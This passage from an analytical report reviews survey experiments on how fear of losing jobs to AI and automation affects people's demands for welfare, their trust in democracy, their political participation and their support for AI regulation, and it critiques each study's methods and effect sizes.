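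Governments may also find it easier to compensate workers harmed by some technologies than by others. Colantone told Bocconi University, where he works, that imports led to the decline of whole industrial districts, while the firms that adopt robots are successful and so produce "resources that can be used to finance redistribution policies". That argument holds when the factory that gains from robots pays tax in the country where the workers who lose out live. Much of the income from AI goes to a few companies, most of them American, so a French or Austrian government might have to compensate its displaced clerks without being able to tax the firms that earn the most from replacing them.

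## What people ask of government when told their job is at risk

A worker who fears for her job has a selfish reason to want a more generous welfare state. Suppose a government paid an extra £5,000 to everyone who lost a job in a given year, and 5% of workers lost one. The scheme would cost £250 per worker. A worker who thinks her own risk is 5% can expect to get back what she pays in. If she learns that it is 20%, she can expect £1,000 for her £250. Political scientists call this the risk-insurance model, according to the University of St. Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025). It predicts that people who come to see their jobs as less safe will want higher benefits and accept the taxes that pay for them.

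Some surveys fit the model. Kurer and Häusermann (2022), in *Automation Risk, Social Policy Preferences, and Political Participation*, surveyed 12,501 people in eight western European countries in late 2018. On average, employed respondents put the chance that technology would take over their job within ten years at 23%. The average was 47% among machine assemblers and 38% among customer service clerks. Workers who gave higher estimates wanted more income protection, but not more spending on education or retraining.

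As with votes, a correlation of this kind doesn't show that fear creates the demand. Researchers can test whether it does with an information experiment, in which they change what people believe about their jobs and then ask them about policy.

### The same figure as good news and bad news

Golin and Rauh (2022), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, tested this online with 4,284 American workers aged 24 to 54 in March and April 2022. Each worker first estimated the chance that they would lose their job, or be unable to find one, within ten years because of automation, robots and AI. The average estimate was 35%. About 18% of workers answered zero, and 38% answered above 50%.

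A computer then randomly assigned half the workers to go straight to questions about policy. The other half first saw a percentage for their occupation next to the one they had just given. Some read that the new percentage came from expert economists at the University of Oxford, and others that it came from people in similar jobs.

The percentage was the average answer that workers in the same occupation had given to the same question in a 2020 survey, which economists at Oxford had analysed, rather than a forecast. Some of these averages must have come from very few people. At least one worker saw a figure 100 points above their own, which is possible only if everyone from that occupation in the 2020 survey had answered 100%. The experiment can still show how workers respond to such a number, even if the number is a poor guide to their prospects.

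Suppose the average for claims handlers is 55%. Irene, who answered 40%, sees that figure in red, 15 points above her own. Her colleague who answered 5% sees a figure 50 points above his. Another handler, who answered 90%, sees the same 55% in green, 35 points below his own. The news is bad for Irene, worse for her colleague and good for the third handler. Golin and Rauh could compare each of them with workers in similar jobs who gave similar first answers but saw no figure.

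Bad news changed what workers wanted, and good news mostly did not. Workers who saw a figure 50 to 100 points above their own differed from comparable workers in several ways:

- They wanted an average income tax rate 4 percentage points higher.
- They wanted a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, roughly twice as large.
- They put their chance of joining a union, or staying in one, 9.3 points higher. Milder bad news raised it by 2.8 points.
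- They placed themselves further to the left, by about 0.2 standard deviations.
- They were no more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation.

The doubling of the basic income that workers wanted is less impressive than it sounds, because Golin and Rauh measured the amount on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a change from nothing to a small sum counts for more than a change from $1,000 a month to $2,000. The average would have risen just as much if one worker in nine had switched from wanting no payment to wanting $1,000 a month and nobody else had changed their mind.

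Bad news also seemed to discourage people from voting. For every 100 points by which the figure exceeded the worker's own estimate, the share who planned not to vote in the next presidential election rose by 5.1 points. The pattern was weak, and the change was not significant in any single group of workers. Support did not clearly shift between the Republicans and the Democrats, so telling workers their risk did not reproduce the move to the right that researchers have found in places with many robots. Those places had gone through years of decline, and parties had campaigned on it.

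The effect on taxes was also far smaller than ordinary survey answers suggest. Among workers who saw no figure, those with no fear of automation wanted an average income tax below 15%, and those certain of losing their job wanted about a third, a difference of more than 18 points for a 100-point difference in fear. In the experiment, news that was 100 points worse raised the preferred tax by 1.9 points. Perhaps most of the difference between fearful and calm workers comes from their incomes, politics or temperament. But seeing one number may also have changed their fears only a little. If workers moved a quarter of the way towards the figure they saw, a 100-point rise in fear would add 7.6 points to the tax they want. Golin and Rauh report no second estimate from workers after they saw the figure, so we cannot tell how far they moved.

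### When people see automation as fair

Other experiments found no effect on policy preferences. In three studies, the political scientist Baobao Zhang told Americans how much automation threatened jobs. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019), she concluded that this neither reduced their opposition to globalisation nor raised their support for policies to prepare workers. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that people kept their views on trade and immigration even after seeing evidence that automation was the bigger risk to jobs. The information did, however, change their beliefs about the threat to American jobs.

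In *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, Ladreit (2022) had 2,977 American adults read a short news story about a food manufacturer laying off 20% of its staff. In one version the company was replacing workers with machines, and the other version gave no reason for the layoffs. Readers of the two versions gave almost identical support to retraining, financial help for the workers, taxes and regulation for firms, tariffs and limits on immigration.

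Both groups read about layoffs, so this comparison can show only whether people react differently when a machine is the cause, not whether the threat of losing a job makes them want more help. Support also had little room to rise, since about three quarters of those who read the version that gave no cause for the layoffs already favoured retraining and financial help.

Ladreit found that reading that machines were to blame made people more likely to think firms were justified in replacing people with robots if the firms got better work at lower cost. In the group given no cause, 35.7% thought so, and the share was 4.2 points higher in the group that read about the machines. The second group also became more worried about what technology would do to American jobs, but not more worried about their own.

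The benefits of automation affect how fair people think it is. Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, surveyed about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. All read about a manufacturer introducing new technology. One group read only about the downsides, from an employee who expected up to 150 people to lose their jobs. A second group read that some jobs would be lost, others would be created and prices might fall, but saw no numbers. The remaining two thirds saw four tables with different figures for jobs, wages and prices.

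People then rated the fairness of the company's decision from 1 to 5. The average was 3.23 among those who read only about costs, 3.68 among those who read the vague account of costs and benefits, and 3.37 among those who saw the tables. The vague account probably did best because it let people imagine better results than the tables showed. On average, the tables listed 100 low-skilled jobs lost, 67 high-skilled jobs gained and a 25% pay cut for the low-skilled workers who stayed.

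Prices mattered most. A 50% price cut raised the average rating to 3.52, from 3.19 with no price change. If Irene's company used the software to halve its premiums, many customers might think it fair to replace her, because they would pay less and few of them settle claims for a living.

The three groups still wanted the same policies. Retraining was the most popular in all of them, and limits on trade and on skilled immigration were the least popular. Magistro and colleagues' result means that reading about the benefits of automation does not change what people want done about it. They could not test whether reading about automation at all does, because every group read something about it.

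### Paying workers or slowing the technology

Most of these experiments tested support for policies that let firms automate and then compensate the workers who lose out, such as unemployment benefits, basic income and early retirement. A government could also try to slow the technology by restricting its use, making firms get their workers' approval first or taxing the machines. Suppose Irene loses a job that pays £22,500 a year and receives £10,000 a year in benefits. She would be £12,500 a year worse off, and she would also lose her colleagues and her standing as a claims handler. A law that delayed the software that would replace her by five years would let her keep her pay, colleagues and standing for that time.

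In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (2022), Gallego, Kuo and colleagues surveyed 3,100 people in the Spanish workforce in late 2018 about both kinds of policy. A third of them, chosen at random, were first asked whether technology would help or harm their own job prospects over the next five years. The question mentioned that technology can both destroy and create jobs, to get people thinking about the subject without pushing them toward either view. Others answered similar questions about trade or the environment, or no such question.

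Among Spanish workers prompted to think about technology, 53% expected it to have good effects on their own prospects and 19% expected bad ones. Support for slowing technology down was 28 points higher on a 100-point scale among the most pessimistic workers than among the most optimistic. The pessimists were no more supportive of unemployment benefits or social services than the optimists, and possibly slightly less.

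The experiment gave similar results. Thinking about technology slightly raised support for slowing it down, mainly among people who were likely to be pessimists, and left support for benefits unchanged. Gallego and colleagues could not ask the comparison group whether they were pessimistic about technology, because the question would have made them think about it too. Instead, they trained a program to predict pessimism from traits such as age, income and politics, and applied it to everyone. The result for pessimists therefore depends on how accurate those predictions were.

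Even so, among Spaniards who answered no earlier question, 66% wanted the government to speed up the adoption of technology and fewer than 5% wanted it slowed. The survey took place four years before ChatGPT and asked about technology in general, so these shares are weak evidence of views on AI now. The more lasting result is that worry changed people's views on slowing technology but not on benefits.

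Two other experiments had similar results. Ladreit cites one by Wu in which reading about automation made Americans more willing to restrict companies' use of new technology but did not, on average, change their views of trade and immigration. In the other, from 2025, Anelli and others showed workers videos of AI doing a task from their own job. The videos increased support for taxes on automation and for AI regulation, but not for redistribution.

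Automation taxes can raise money for displaced workers, and they can slow automation by making it more expensive to replace workers. Golin and Rauh counted a robot tax as redistribution, but the workers who watched the videos may have seen it as a way to slow automation, since they wanted the tax but not more redistribution.

Spanish workers may also have rejected higher benefits because of how Gallego and colleagues worded the question. They asked whether to spend more on unemployment benefits "if it means raising taxes", while Kurer and Häusermann asked whether the government should increase benefits, without mentioning the cost. Workers in routine jobs often have middling incomes, so they may expect to pay for benefits that mostly go to others. In the insurance example, the scheme costs £250 per worker on average, but a better-paid worker might owe £600 and need a 12% risk of losing their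 job to break even. The difference in wording could explain why threatened workers favour benefits in one survey and not in the other. It can't explain Golin and Rauh's results, though, because the workers in their study accepted higher taxes.

Golin and Rauh did not ask about slowing technology, but they found more interest in unions among workers who received the worst news about their jobs, which fits the same pattern. A union can bargain over how a company introduces software, so joining one is a way for workers to protect their current jobs.

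### Reassuring news

Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, tested whether good news about jobs makes people want less from government. In early 2019 they surveyed 3,066 working-age people in the United States and 2,081 in Germany. More than half expected digital technology to raise unemployment, and more than a quarter worried about becoming unemployed themselves.

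One randomly chosen group read that technology does not necessarily reduce employment, because it can make firms more competitive. The text cited a study of 17 countries that found robots did not reduce total working hours. Reading this lowered people's concern about rising unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations, but their concern about their own jobs fell only slightly, and possibly by chance. Another group read that robots had shifted work from less skilled to more skilled people. This text had little effect, probably because most people already thought so.

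On average, the reassuring text did not change what people wanted from government. But before anyone read it, Arntz and colleagues had asked whether technology would raise or lower the value of human work, and the answers to that question divided people's reactions:

- Optimists, who expected the value to rise, wanted less government help.
- People who expected no change wanted somewhat more.
- Pessimists wanted as much help as before, even though they had become less worried about unemployment.

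The optimists behaved as the risk-insurance model predicts. The increase among people in the middle is harder to explain. Arntz and colleagues speculate that some people in this group had thought the problem too big for any government to solve, and that help seemed worth paying for once the problem looked smaller. If they are right, the most frightening forecasts could reduce support for benefits among people who conclude that nothing will work.

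Arntz and colleagues also could not tell whether the text had a lasting effect. Four weeks later, they questioned 2,225 of the Americans again. The people who had read the text were still less worried than at the start of the study, but so were the people who had read nothing. About a week earlier, the comedian John Oliver had devoted much of a television programme to automation, with a similar message, and the researchers had no record of who had watched it.

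### People who had just used ChatGPT

Being told about a threat may matter less than seeing what the technology can do. For *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) recruited 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts, though 23% never used it. In July 2023 everyone did three short tasks. They improved an email about a dispute at work, judged which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answered questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged a randomly chosen 504 to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

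Using ChatGPT did not make people more afraid for their jobs, contrary to what Haslberger and colleagues had predicted. Users became 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to think that AI would benefit them and that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. They were 7 to 10 points less likely to see it as a threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some of its uses.

Yet the ChatGPT users also wanted more from government. Their support for government training rose clearly, the evidence that they became more supportive of unemployment benefits and guaranteed jobs was weaker, and they placed themselves further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that people who had found ChatGPT useful expected to gain from it themselves and wanted help for those who would not. This would be the policy version of sociotropic voting. The researchers proposed this explanation only after their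 prediction had failed, so it needs to be tested separately.

Men and women also responded differently. Only men became more supportive of training. Support for unemployment benefits rose by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale among men and fell by about as much among women, so the small average increase partly reflects the larger number of men in the sample. The shift to the left may also be smaller than it seems, because people reported their ideology after answering questions about benefits and training, and those who had just supported both may have wanted to sound consistent.

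The British ChatGPT users wanted fewer limits on AI, while the workers who watched the 2025 videos wanted more regulation. The users were in charge of a tool that helped them finish small tasks, whereas the viewers watched AI do part of their job without them. Irene might feel either way, depending on whether her company gives her software to draft letters or shows her that the software can draft them alone.

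### Why the experiments disagree

| Study | Participants | What researchers varied | Help for workers | Limits or taxes on technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golin and Rauh | 4,284 US workers, 2022 | Whether workers saw a risk figure for their occupation | More after bad news | No clear change in robot tax |
| Ladreit | 2,977 US adults, 2022 | Whether a story blamed layoffs on machines | No change | No change in support for taxing or regulating firms |
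| Magistro and colleagues | About 8,000 people in four countries, 2022 | Whether a story covered the benefits of automation as well as its costs | No change | No change |
| Gallego and colleagues | 3,100 Spanish workers, 2018 | Whether people first thought about technology and their job | No change | More among likely pessimists |
| Arntz and colleagues | 5,147 people in the US and Germany, 2019 | Whether people read reassuring evidence | Less among optimists, somewhat more among neutrals | Not tested |
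| Haslberger and colleagues | 1,041 British ChatGPT account holders, 2023 | Whether people used ChatGPT for three tasks | More support for training | Less support for limits |

The disagreement between Golin and Rauh and the studies that found nothing is smaller than it looks. In Golin and Rauh's experiment, about 55% of the workers who saw a figure got bad news and the rest got good news, and the average figure was only 2.4 points above the worker's own estimate. On their index of support for redistribution, seeing any figure added 0.06 standard deviations, and each 100 points of bad news added another 0.22. The average effect was therefore

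0.06 + 0.024 × 0.22 = 0.065 standard deviations.

Ladreit designed her experiment to detect effects of 0.13 or more, so she would probably have missed it if her story had changed support for benefits by 0.065. Golin and Rauh found larger effects mainly because they knew who had received bad news and could look at those workers separately.

The studies also differed in whose jobs the information was about. Ladreit's readers worried more about the country but no more about themselves, so the risk-insurance model does not predict that they would want more insurance. Golin and Rauh's workers saw a figure for their own occupation. But personal risk can't be the whole explanation. Haslberger and colleagues note that Zhang gave some people information about their own jobs without changing their views on policy, while British ChatGPT users wanted more training for others without fearing for themselves.

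Losing work may affect people's views more than any figure or story. Ladreit cites an American study by Jeffrey and Matakos in which reading about automation and inequality had little effect on most people, but did seem to change views on redistribution among those who had recently lost work in the pandemic. In her own experiment, people who had ever been unemployed reacted no more strongly than others in their support for benefits. She suggests that many of them no longer felt the distress vividly. If recent experience is what matters, graduates whose applications are going unanswered may respond more strongly to news about AI than Irene does, even though she has more to lose.

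Whether politicians call automation unfair may also matter. Magistro and colleagues describe a British experiment by Jeffrey in which a text about automation, written in the language of political campaigns, made people more likely to call the resulting inequality unfair, which in turn raised their support for redistribution. Gallego and colleagues suspect that threatened workers in Spain did not ask for compensation partly because few politicians had connected it with automation. AI was still not a strongly polarising issue in rich democracies in March 2026, according to Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), so most people in these experiments had probably not heard a party tell them which policy to support.

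## Trust in democracy and willingness to take part

Fear of losing work to AI could push people to vote, campaign or sign petitions for government action, or it could convince them that politics is no help. In earlier research, bad news about their jobs seemed to make some American workers less likely to plan to vote, and European routine workers who became unemployed tended to abstain. Two studies from early 2026 tested how trust and participation change when people have only heard that AI may take jobs.

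### Satisfaction with democracy in 38 countries

*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) begins with a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI mainly replaces workers were less satisfied with democracy than people who thought it mainly creates jobs. They were also less politically engaged with technology. This engagement covers discussions, civic participation and helping to design technology policy, according to LMU's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy* (2026). Both links remained after the researchers controlled for political, social and technology-related differences.

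According to *AI job fears linked to lower trust in democracy* (Tognetti, 2026), the interviews took place in April and May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. Opinion was only slightly pessimistic. The science blog post *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy* gives the average answer as 3.16 on a five-point scale. A group of 100 people would have this average if 39 answered 4, 23 answered 2 and the rest answered 3, so the post overstates the pessimism when it calls the average "well above the neutral midpoint". In 2024, 66% of EU citizens thought that AI would destroy more jobs than it created, according to Verian's *Artificial intelligence and the future of work*. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports similar pessimism in a 37-country survey.

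General discontent could explain why people who are pessimistic about AI are also less satisfied with democracy. *Artificial Intelligence Perceptions and Life Satisfaction* (Hinks, 2024), which also used European data from 2021, found that people with negative views of AI were less satisfied with their lives. Distrust of government could also cause fear of AI, since people who don't trust the government to protect them have more reason to fear machines. Arntz and colleagues found that fear of automation was strongly associated with trust in government, especially in the United States, but a single survey cannot show which came first.

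### Two accounts of the future

Granulo, Raff and Fuchs ran two experiments, one with 1,202 people in Britain and one with 1,200 in the United States. They preregistered both, recording their plans before collecting the data. Each participant saw a scenario in which AI either eliminated more jobs than it created or created more than it eliminated. Those who saw the job-loss scenario reported greater erosion of trust in democracy and were less willing to engage politically with future AI developments. An earlier version of the paper reported the same pattern among 400 Americans.

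The paper's abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and the blog post calls the effect "very large" without giving a figure. The sample sizes do set a minimum for the significant effects. With about 600 people in each group, the difference between two averages has a standard error of √(1/600 + 1/600), or 0.058 standard deviations, and a difference has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant. The significant effects must therefore have been at least about 0.11 standard deviations, or about 0.2 in the experiment with 400 people.

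By a common convention, a "very large" effect is more than a full standard deviation. Arntz and colleagues' reassuring text lowered concern about unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations, so it would be very surprising if one short reading had a very large effect on people's general trust in democracy. Such a large effect would be more believable if participants were saying how they would feel in the future they had just read about.

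The experiments also had no control group that read neither scenario. Suppose people who read nothing would score 50 for trust on a 100-point scale. If the job-replacing group scored 44 and the job-creating group 50, pessimism would have lowered trust. If they scored 50 and 56, optimism would have raised trust and pessimism would have had no effect. The gap is six points either way, so the experiments can't distinguish the two cases. In the University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*, Raff warns that a debate focused on job losses could have "unintended side effects for democracy". That warning fits the first case, but in the second such a debate would leave trust unchanged.

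### What a low trust score means

In the 1960s the political scientist David Easton distinguished between support for what a government is doing and support for the political system itself. A person can be angry with ministers and still want to choose the next ones by election. Questions about satisfaction with democracy measure both kinds of support, and people whose party has just lost usually report less satisfaction than people whose party has won.

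Someone who reads that AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates may then report less trust in democratic institutions because they think parliament has been slow to deal with AI, which would be a reason to vote. They may also think that elections no longer matter because technology companies make the decisions, which would be a reason to stay at home. Both experiments found lower willingness to engage politically, which fits the second explanation better, but the University of Vienna notes that the researchers did not study the psychological mechanism.

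### A politician's speech and a petition

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. In the control group of 3,304 people, who were given nothing to read, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs within five years, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, and 45% said they would sign a petition about it.

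Everyone else read one of three short speeches by an imaginary politician. In the optimistic speech, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The balanced speech combined the two. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene, and could choose one of three Change.org petitions that matched the speeches.

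| Outcome | Control group | After optimistic speech | After balanced speech | After pessimistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want politicians to intervene | 64% | −2.6 points | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Would sign any petition | 45% | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 (not significant) |
| Would sign the optimistic petition | 12% | −1.3 (not significant) | −3.4 | −0.9 (not significant) |
| Would sign the balanced petition | 16% | +0.6 (not significant) | +1.3 (not significant) | +0.8 (not significant) |
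| Would sign the pessimistic petition | 17% | −2.3 | −1.4 (not significant) | +0.9 (not significant) |

The pessimistic speech made people want more from politicians but did not make them more willing to ask for it. It also raised the share who gave job losses as a reason for or against intervention by 12.1 percentage points. No speech clearly increased signatures for its own petition. The optimistic speech reduced support for the pessimistic petition, and the balanced speech reduced support for the optimistic one.

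Demand for action rose by 10.8 points in Italy, 6.3 in the United States and 2.7 in Germany, though chance could explain the German rise. The pessimistic speech did not clearly change willingness to sign in any of the three countries.

The speeches also did not change people's estimates of their own risk of losing a job to technology, so the extra demand for action seems to come from worry about the country. The results by age fit this. Among people over 65, few of whom have a job to lose, the pessimistic speech raised willingness to sign by 6.7 points. Among people under 35, whose prospects AI has probably hurt most, willingness fell by 1.8 points, a change that could easily be due to chance. Battiston and colleagues checked more than a dozen groups, so one striking result among them is weak evidence. However, the rise in support for the pessimistic petition among over-65s was about four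 times its standard error.

### Saying and signing

About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition. At the end of the survey they saw a link to the one they had chosen, and 320 people signed it. That is about 3% of the sample, or about one in fifteen of those who had said they would sign.

People who chose the balanced petition were the most likely to actually sign it. The balanced petition received 52% of the real signatures, the pessimistic one 36% and the optimistic one 12%. Combining these shares with the stated choices suggests that roughly 9% of those who chose the balanced petition signed it, compared with 6% for the pessimistic petition and 3% for the optimistic one.

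Several things could explain why more participants said they would sign a petition than did. Saying yes in a survey commits people to nothing, while signing meant leaving an anonymous survey to support a cause in public. The researchers had added about 30 fake signatures to each petition so that early signers would not feel exposed, but that may not have reassured everyone. They had also wanted to show the link as soon as people had chosen, but the polling company did not allow it, so participants had to answer more questions first.

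Battiston and colleagues calculate that 3% of the population would amount to 6.8 million signatures in the United States. That estimate is too high, because the survey showed every participant a petition, while most real petitions reach only a few people.

The researchers could not match signatures on Change.org to the speech each person had read, so the experiment shows only how the speeches affected intentions to sign. If one in fifteen people who say they will sign actually do so, the three-point fall after the optimistic speech would mean about two fewer signatures per 1,000 people. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs also measured willingness, so a large fall in their results may mean only a small fall in action if most people who said they were willing would never have acted.

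Arntz and colleagues observed real behaviour by asking participants to decide how much to donate to charity. People who expected automation to raise unemployment or inequality donated less, though they were more willing to retrain and to change occupation. This correlation can't show that fear made them less generous, but it fits the idea that people who expect hard times put their own needs before a cause.

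### Where the two studies disagree

Granulo, Raff and Fuchs found that people in Britain and the United States who read that AI would replace workers were less willing to engage politically than people who read that it would create jobs. The other study found the opposite when it compared a pessimistic speech with an optimistic one. People who read the pessimistic speech were about 3.8 points more willing to sign a petition, a difference too large to put down to chance.

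Differences in the outcomes measured may explain this. Willingness to engage with future AI developments is vague, and someone who expects the worst may see little point in it. Signing a petition to protect workers is a specific action that a worried person can take in a minute. The texts also differed. The scenarios described what AI would do to jobs, while the speeches came from a politician who promised to respond, so readers of the pessimistic speech learned that someone in politics cared about the danger to jobs.

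The control group in the three-country study read no speech and answered no questions about one, so some of the drop in willingness may come from tiredness or irritation. If reading any speech lowers willingness by three points, the content of the pessimistic speech must have raised it by about four. A third group that read an equally long text about something else, such as medical research, would settle this. In the British and American experiments everybody read a text, but none of the texts was neutral.

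On the evidence so far, fear can raise people's demands without raising their participation, but only the three-country study measured both. Battiston and colleagues also asked participants to rate their trust in the government, political parties, trade unions and tech tycoons from 0 to 10, but they do not report whether the speeches changed these ratings. The study had a control group, so the ratings could show whether pessimism lowers trust or optimism raises it.

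### How long one reading lasts

Two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again. The four groups no longer differed detectably in whether they wanted politicians to intervene or in which policies they preferred. The follow-up sample was large enough to detect only differences of about five points or more between two groups. The original 6.7-point effect had therefore probably shrunk, but an effect of two or three points could have gone undetected.

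In between, Donald Trump had won the American election and the German government had collapsed. About 40% of respondents had also read at least one article about automation or AI, which would tend to make the groups more alike. Half said they had become more active on the subject or soon would, mostly by talking to family, friends and colleagues, though their record with the petitions is a reason to give this less weight.

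The researchers suggest that a speech like theirs works by bringing a subject to mind, and that this effect wears off sooner than the effect of learning a new fact. In the earlier German and American experiment, the effect of reassuring evidence seemed to last longer, but people who had read nothing also became less worried. Neither result shows whether the effect of repeated warnings would build up or fade as readers got used to them.

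The effects roughly doubled when the researchers kept only the more attentive readers, those who had made fewer than three mistakes in questions about the speech. This is partly because the filter removed careless people only from the groups that read a speech, since the control group had no such questions.

### Why parties say little about AI

Few politicians campaign on the issue, although nearly two thirds of people want them to act. Battiston and colleagues sorted party leaders' Facebook posts since 2020, and the latest manifestos of the two main parties in each country, by subject. AI and automation hardly appeared. The method understates them somewhat because it counts each post only under its main subject, so a post about wages that mentions robots once would count as being about the economy.

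Their explanation is that the subject doesn't reward the parties that might use it:

- Populist parties do well out of issues that drive voters apart, but the speeches mostly weakened the opinions people already had. Optimists reacted more to bad news and pessimists to good news.
- Centre-left parties would normally offer redistribution and centre-right parties lighter regulation. The pessimistic speech raised support for redistribution no more than the optimistic one did, so neither side gains much from its usual offer.
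- Nobody knows yet who will win and who will lose from AI, so a party that commits itself early may choose the wrong voters to defend.

Voters are also divided over AI's economic effects, which makes campaigning on the issue risky. In *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, 37.5% of respondents thought AI would cause a range of economic harms, 33.5% thought it would mostly complement workers and benefit firms and consumers, and the rest were sceptical or unsure. A party that promised to slow AI down would please the first group and annoy the second, and neither is a majority.

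The claim that talking about AI reduces polarisation is less well supported. The researchers measure polarisation as 4 × the share of optimists × the share of pessimists, which is 1 if people split evenly into two camps and 0 if one camp is empty. Among people with a clear view before the experiment, 16% were optimists and 52% pessimists, so the index was 4 × 0.16 × 0.52, or 0.33. Among those who signed a petition, it was 4 × 0.12 × 0.36, or 0.17. But the petitions that the control group said they would sign give about 0.40, so the fall appears only among the 320 people who actually signed. Compared with no speech, the balanced and optimistic speeches lowered the index for the petitions people said they would sign, while the pessimistic speech, which a populist would be most likely to give, raised it very slightly.

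Reading three paragraphs by an unknown politician is also a poor test of what happens when a party repeats a message for years. The China shock took about a decade to affect who won seats in Congress. In the control group, 30% had no clear opinion on AI and jobs, and parties' silence may be one reason for this rather than a response to it. The silence may also be ending. Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026), in *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, think that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, with a warning that humans could lose control of AI, may mark a turning point in the politics of AI.

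### Telling people that AI's course can be shaped

Granulo and his colleagues suggest that governments and the media could protect trust by telling people that AI's effect on work is "not predetermined" and that democratic choices can shape it. Their experiments did not test this message. The optimistic scenario told people that AI would create jobs, but did not suggest that they could influence the outcome.

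The imaginary politician's three speeches came closer. Each included the line "Our response to this challenge will define the character of our nation" and promised policies. None made people more willing to sign a petition, and the balanced one, which described the future as uncertain and promised "thoughtful interventions", reduced willingness the most. Perhaps readers took the promise to mean that somebody else was dealing with the problem. A message about what citizens themselves can decide might work differently. For example, it could tell Irene that a public consultation on software in insurance closes on 30 April and explain how to reply.

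Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same forecast of job losses. One randomly chosen group would also read that politics can shape the outcome, another would read about the consultation, and the researchers would count the replies to the consultation. They would also need to ask about trust again after the government had responded, because if Irene takes part and the government ignores what she wrote, she may trust it less than if nobody had invited her.

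## Job fears and support for AI regulation

In September 2026, 64% of American adults said that AI was developing too quickly. Far fewer fear for their own jobs. The highest recent figure is from Gallup, which found that 27% of workers worried that technology would make their job obsolete. About six in ten adults work, so these workers are about 16% of all adults. Even if all of them thought AI was developing too quickly, they would be only a quarter of the people who think so. The rest must have other reasons, which may include fear for other people's jobs.

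### How many people want AI slowed or regulated

The 64% comes from a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC. Only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly, and about a quarter were content with the pace (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Other polls in 2026 had similar results. In January, Fox News found that 6 in 10 registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly. The share who thought AI was advancing too quickly was 63% in a February poll by Pew Research Center (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026) and 71% in a May poll by YouGov (*More expect artificial intelligence to affect economy negatively than positively*, 2026).

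People who think AI is moving too fast may not want new laws, so it helps to ask about regulation directly. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. In the same survey, 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade, so at least 23% of adults (65 − 42) thought the government had done too little but did not expect a negative effect. Even among people who expected a very positive effect, 43% said the government had done too little, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*.

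General opinion of AI is also negative. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that recruited people at random rather than through panels anyone can join, and negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% took the middle answer. In Quinnipiac University's, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected the reverse. But the comparison covers feelings about AI, not support for any rule, and the Annenberg figures show that the two do not always go together.

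Many people who want AI regulated also doubt that the government can do it well. In the Fox News poll, 63% had little faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, and in the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle it.

### What people chose in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025. Participants first rated how much they agreed that AI requires regulation, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 5.28.

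They then compared imaginary proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal had three features, which a computer set at random:

- Its purpose was either to protect people from AI harms or to promote innovation.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would write the rules.
- The rules would apply either nationally or internationally.

In a conjoint experiment, each participant chose between nine pairs of proposals for AI rules, three about AI at work, three about policing and three about war. For example, a participant might have to choose between national safety rules written by technology firms and international innovation rules written by governments. Because these features varied at random, comparing how often people chose safety proposals and innovation proposals shows the effect of the purpose alone.

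The table gives the difference that each feature made to how often people chose a proposal, in percentage points.

| Country | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1–7) | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | 5.30 | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| United States | 5.40 | +16.8 | +2.8 | +0.4 (not significant) |
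| South Africa | 5.07 | +14.2 | −3.0 (not significant) | +7.0 |
| Brazil | 5.28 | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| India | 4.77 | +3.0 (not significant) | +1.6 (not significant) | +5.4 |
| China | 5.59 | +1.3 (not significant) | +10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | 5.28 | +12.5 | +2.9 | +2.9 |

A proposal's purpose mattered about four times as much as who would write the rules or where they would apply. Across all seven countries, people chose international safety rules written by governments about 59% of the time and national innovation rules written by firms about 41%.

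Support for AI regulation is hard to interpret without knowing what people mean by the word. Chinese participants agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation, yet they showed little preference for safety over innovation. They may have understood regulation as government direction of a technology they wanted more of.

### Whether workers at risk want more regulation

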